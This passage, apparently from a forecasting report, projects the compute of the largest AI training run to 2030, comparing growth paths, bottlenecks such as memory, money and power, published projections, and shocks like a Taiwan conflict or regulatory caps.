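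Money is the first limit in the middle rows because it holds supply growth to about 2x a year, compared with 2.3x for memory and 2.5x for fabs. At 4x a year, the power needed approaches the 16 GW at the top of EPRI's range for the end of 2030. At 5x, a run could stay within that range only if it was longer than Astra and used its chips more efficiently. The rows assume that developers can pay for this, although a $680 billion site would cost nearly as much as the combined 2026 capex of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta.

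### Why a constant growth rate misleads

OpenAI already has enough chips for a much larger training run in 2027, but memory will probably be the tightest input that year, followed by money from 2028 and power around 2030.

Forecasters who disagree about the main bottleneck are sometimes describing different years. Patel calls clean rooms, the dust-free halls where fabs make chips, the biggest bottleneck in chipmaking in 2026 and 2027, and expects lithography machines to become the limit later, according to Longport. The insurance broker Howden expects hardware shortages to ease by late 2027 or early 2028, while a lack of power could halt new data-center construction by 2030, according to TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*. The "10x" in that headline compares growth rates (19% a year for data-center demand and 2% for the grid), not amounts of power.

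A more realistic version of each path therefore starts fast and slows down:

| Growth in the largest run | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 to September 2027 | 3x | 4x | 5x |
| To September 2028 | 2.2x | 4x | 5x |
| To September 2029 | 1.8x | 3x | 4x |
| Yearly rate after that | 1.8x | 2.5x | 4x |
| **Run in mid-2030 (FLOP)** | **2e28** | **1e29** | **3e29** |
| Average growth per year | 2.2x | 3.4x | 4.5x |

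The median path reaches 1.6e28 FLOP in September 2028, about 40% more than constant growth of 3.4x a year would give. The two paths meet in mid-2030, when the largest run is growing only 2.5x a year. Extending the 3.4x average to mid-2032 would overestimate the largest run by a factor of 1.8.

It could also take until 2029 or 2030 to confirm that growth slowed in 2028. After one year, growth of 4x per year yields only 1.6 times as much compute as growth of 2.5x per year, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in a single compute estimate.

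### What moves the result most

The table changes one assumption at a time in the path where training compute grows 4x a year until the start of 2028 and 2.5x a year after that. This path leads from Astra to 6e28 FLOP.

| Assumption | Alternatives | Run in mid-2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's compute | half or double the estimate | 3e28 to 1.2e29 |
| Base run | Grok 4 instead of Astra | 1.6e29 |
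| Start of the slowdown | 2027 or 2030 | 4e28 to 1.5e29 |
| Growth after the start of 2028 | 1.4x or 4x a year | 1.4e28 to 1.9e29 |

The growth rate after 2028 has the largest effect on the final training run's compute, changing it up to 14-fold. The date of the slowdown and the uncertainty about Astra's compute each change it about fourfold. Each year of delay in the slowdown multiplies the final run's compute by 1.6.

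Using Grok 4 as the base run multiplies the result by 2.6, because it assumes that training compute has grown 4x a year since July 2025. The compute used in the largest known run has not grown that fast.

Investment is the hardest input to predict. In Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the plausible values for investment in the largest training run in 2030 span a factor of about 300, while those for hardware efficiency and run length span factors of only 3 to 10.

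How much the three paths differ also depends on whether the limits ease together. Suppose supply has an 80% chance of growing 1.8x to 2.5x a year, and a rising share has an 80% chance of multiplying that growth by a further 1.1x to 2x. If the two always move together, the largest run has an 80% chance of growing 2x to 5x a year. If they are independent, high values of one often coincide with low values of the other, and the range narrows to 2.2x to 4.4x. By 2030, the top of the range in FLOP would then be about 13 times the bottom, rather than about 33 times.

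The same applies to the inputs behind supply. Suppose memory, fabs, power and money each have a 50% chance of growing fast enough for the high path. The chance that all four do is about 6% if they are independent, but could be as high as 50% if strong AI revenue drives them all.

But the customer demand behind this revenue can also hold back training, because serving customers takes more chips, as it did at OpenAI in 2025. Chip supply and the share of chips used by the largest training run may therefore partly offset each other, which makes the extremes of 2x and 5x less likely than they appear when each input is considered separately.

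### Published projections compared

Most published projections for 2030 are between 5e28 and 3e29 FLOP when converted to the same scale, although their descriptions of the outlook differ greatly.

| Projection | Growth per year | Largest run around 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| *AI in 2030* | 4x to 5x | 1e29 |
| Epoch AI's model-count scenarios | 4.6x (median) | 4e28, 3e29 and 1.5e30 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | (a ceiling) | 2e30 |
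| *Slowdown After 2028* | 3.55x, then 1.4x | 8e28 |
| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 3.5x | 5e28 |

*AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, extrapolates existing trends unless there is an obvious reason for them to stop. In it, Epoch AI concludes that training compute will probably keep growing 4x to 5x a year and reach 1e29 FLOP by 2030. That is nearly the same size as the run on the median path. Starting from Astra, training compute would have to grow 4x a year to reach 1e29 FLOP by the beginning of 2030, but only 2.9x a year to reach it by the end. "By 2030" could mean either date, and the gap between these two growth rates is most of the difference between the median and high paths.

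The report also says that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times as much compute as today's. If "today's" means Grok 4, that is 5e29 FLOP, five times the other figure and slightly above the high path.

For its model-count scenarios, Epoch AI assumed the largest cluster in 2030 would cost $30 billion, $200 billion or $1 trillion. Under its central assumptions about chip prices and the length of training runs, these clusters would train models with roughly 4e28, 3e29 and 1.5e30 FLOP. In the $30 billion scenario, AI progress disappoints and developers finish only the clusters already under construction. In the $1 trillion scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy soon.

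Epoch first planned a median scenario of $300 billion and a high scenario of $2 trillion, but lowered both after adding up the power that all the projected training runs would need. The reduced median and high scenarios still imply about 50 GW and 700 GW for training in 2030, and Epoch considers the high one plausible but unlikely. Projecting a single run in isolation can be misleading, because the runs of all developers together use about five times as much compute as the largest one.

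The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), gives a much higher number because that number is a ceiling, not a forecast. According to the report, AI progress could plausibly slow because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its current pace, or speed up dramatically.

The main disagreement is about spending after 2028. *Slowdown After 2028* projects that a training system will cost $140 billion in 2028 and be capable of a 5e28 FLOP run. At the same pace, a system would cost $770 billion by 2030, which the essay describes as unaffordable unless AI has become far more valuable. If spending stayed flat, compute growth would fall to 1.4x a year, all from better price-performance.

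A commenter on the essay estimates a milder slowdown by starting from chips instead of money. In this estimate, training compute now grows about 3.4x a year, with hardware improving 1.35x, chip production growing 1.65x and the share of chips used for training growing 1.5x. Growth would later fall to about 1.56x a year, with hardware improving 1.2x, production growing 1.3x and the training share constant. Part of the difference from the essay is that chip designers may accept lower profit margins when demand weakens, so a constant budget would buy more chips. That could happen only once, however, and would raise the level of compute more than its long-term growth rate.

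OpenAI's plans imply a slowdown at about the same time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) converts the company's spending projections into computing power and finds that growth would stay close to the 2018–2025 trend until about 2028, then slow. These figures cover all of OpenAI's research compute, so the largest training run could grow faster for a while by using a larger share of it.

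The same paper estimates how such a slowdown would affect the abilities of AI agents, measured by how long the software tasks they can complete would take a human. With slower compute growth, agents would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. The model assumes that progress in algorithms depends on compute for experiments, not on the number of human or AI researchers. If AI researchers can make up for scarce compute, the delay would be shorter.

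*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) shows how much the starting point matters. In its current-trend scenario, compute grows 3.5x a year, the top of the median range, and reaches about 2.5e31 FLOP in 2035, 80,000 times the 2026 level. But it starts from about 3e26 FLOP, less than a third of Astra's compute. The paper's most optimistic scenario requires growth of about 10x a year and ends near the thermodynamic limit for conventional computers at room temperature, so the paper treats it as a stress test.

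Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that the world's AI capacity will grow from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to 370 GW by 2031, an average of 1.65x a year. Annual growth falls from 2.2x to 1.25x over that period, mainly because of limits on lithography. If efficiency improves 1.4x a year, computing power would grow 2.3x a year, close to the middle cases for memory and fabs.

The IEA's forecast is much lower. Adding its 90 GW of new AI capacity to the same starting point gives about 120 GW by 2030, or annual growth of 1.3x in power and 1.9x in compute. The consultancy Enverus also expects modest growth, with AI chip production reaching 25 GW a year in 2030 (range 18 to 35 GW). Europe 2031's forecast requires an average of nearly 70 GW a year. The difference remains after converting the units because it reflects real disagreement about how fast factories and grids can expand.

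### Shocks that could break the paths

**Conflict over Taiwan.** A war or blockade that stopped TSMC's production would reduce chip supply more than any other single event, but existing chips would keep working. If production stopped at the start of 2028, the world would have roughly 115 million H100e. A run as long as Astra's could reach 3e28 FLOP with 6% of that capacity, or 8e28 with 17%. The largest run could therefore keep growing for a year or two before the lack of new chips stopped its growth. TSMC's plants in Arizona would replace only part of the lost output.

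**Regulation or an agreed slowdown.** A compute threshold does not necessarily limit growth. The EU's AI Act uses 1e25 FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risks, and training Astra took 100 times that amount. But if governments banned runs above 1e28 FLOP, the largest run would stop growing in early 2028 on the high path, around May 2028 on the median path and around May 2029 on the low path.

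A pause in training might have little lasting effect on the size of training runs. If companies kept building data centers during a one-year pause, the first run afterward could use all the chips they had added and return to the earlier growth path. To slow growth for longer, an agreement would also have to limit chips or data centers.

**Investment could fall.** Goldman Sachs expects AI capex to peak as early as the first half of 2027, according to UDN's *SemiAnalysis示警 AI基建潮降溫...牽動台鏈*. The research firm Gartner warned in October that $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure could face steep write-downs by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *Gartner Warns $3.5 Trillion AI Investments In Jeopardy*. Its chief forecaster, John Lovelock, said there was already more computing capacity than demand. That conflicts with the rising rental prices and usage limits of 2026, although he was also counting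 computation that companies give away.

A write-down reduces the value of chips in company accounts but leaves the chips in place, and bankrupt owners may rent them out cheaply. The loss of training compute comes from companies ordering fewer new chips. If supply was growing 2.1x a year, and spending halved in 2028 and then stayed flat, the world's stock at the end of 2029 would be about 225 million H100e instead of 520 million, or 2.3 times smaller. The forum essay *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* similarly estimates that a bubble might leave compute up to three times lower by 2031.

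AI could speed up the buildout by helping to design chips and plan construction, though Epoch AI calls faster construction of this kind very speculative. The effect before 2030 would probably be limited, because existing factories would still have to make the improved chips. If AI sped up chip improvement from 1.4x to 2x a year, and the first such chips arrived at the start of 2029, a training run in mid-2030 would have at most 1.7 times as much compute as it otherwise would.

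AI that can do research would also need chips of its own. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, the leading company in 2027 uses 35% of its compute for experiments, 20% to generate training data and about 20% for training runs. Automated research could therefore speed up AI progress while reducing the share of chips available for the largest run.
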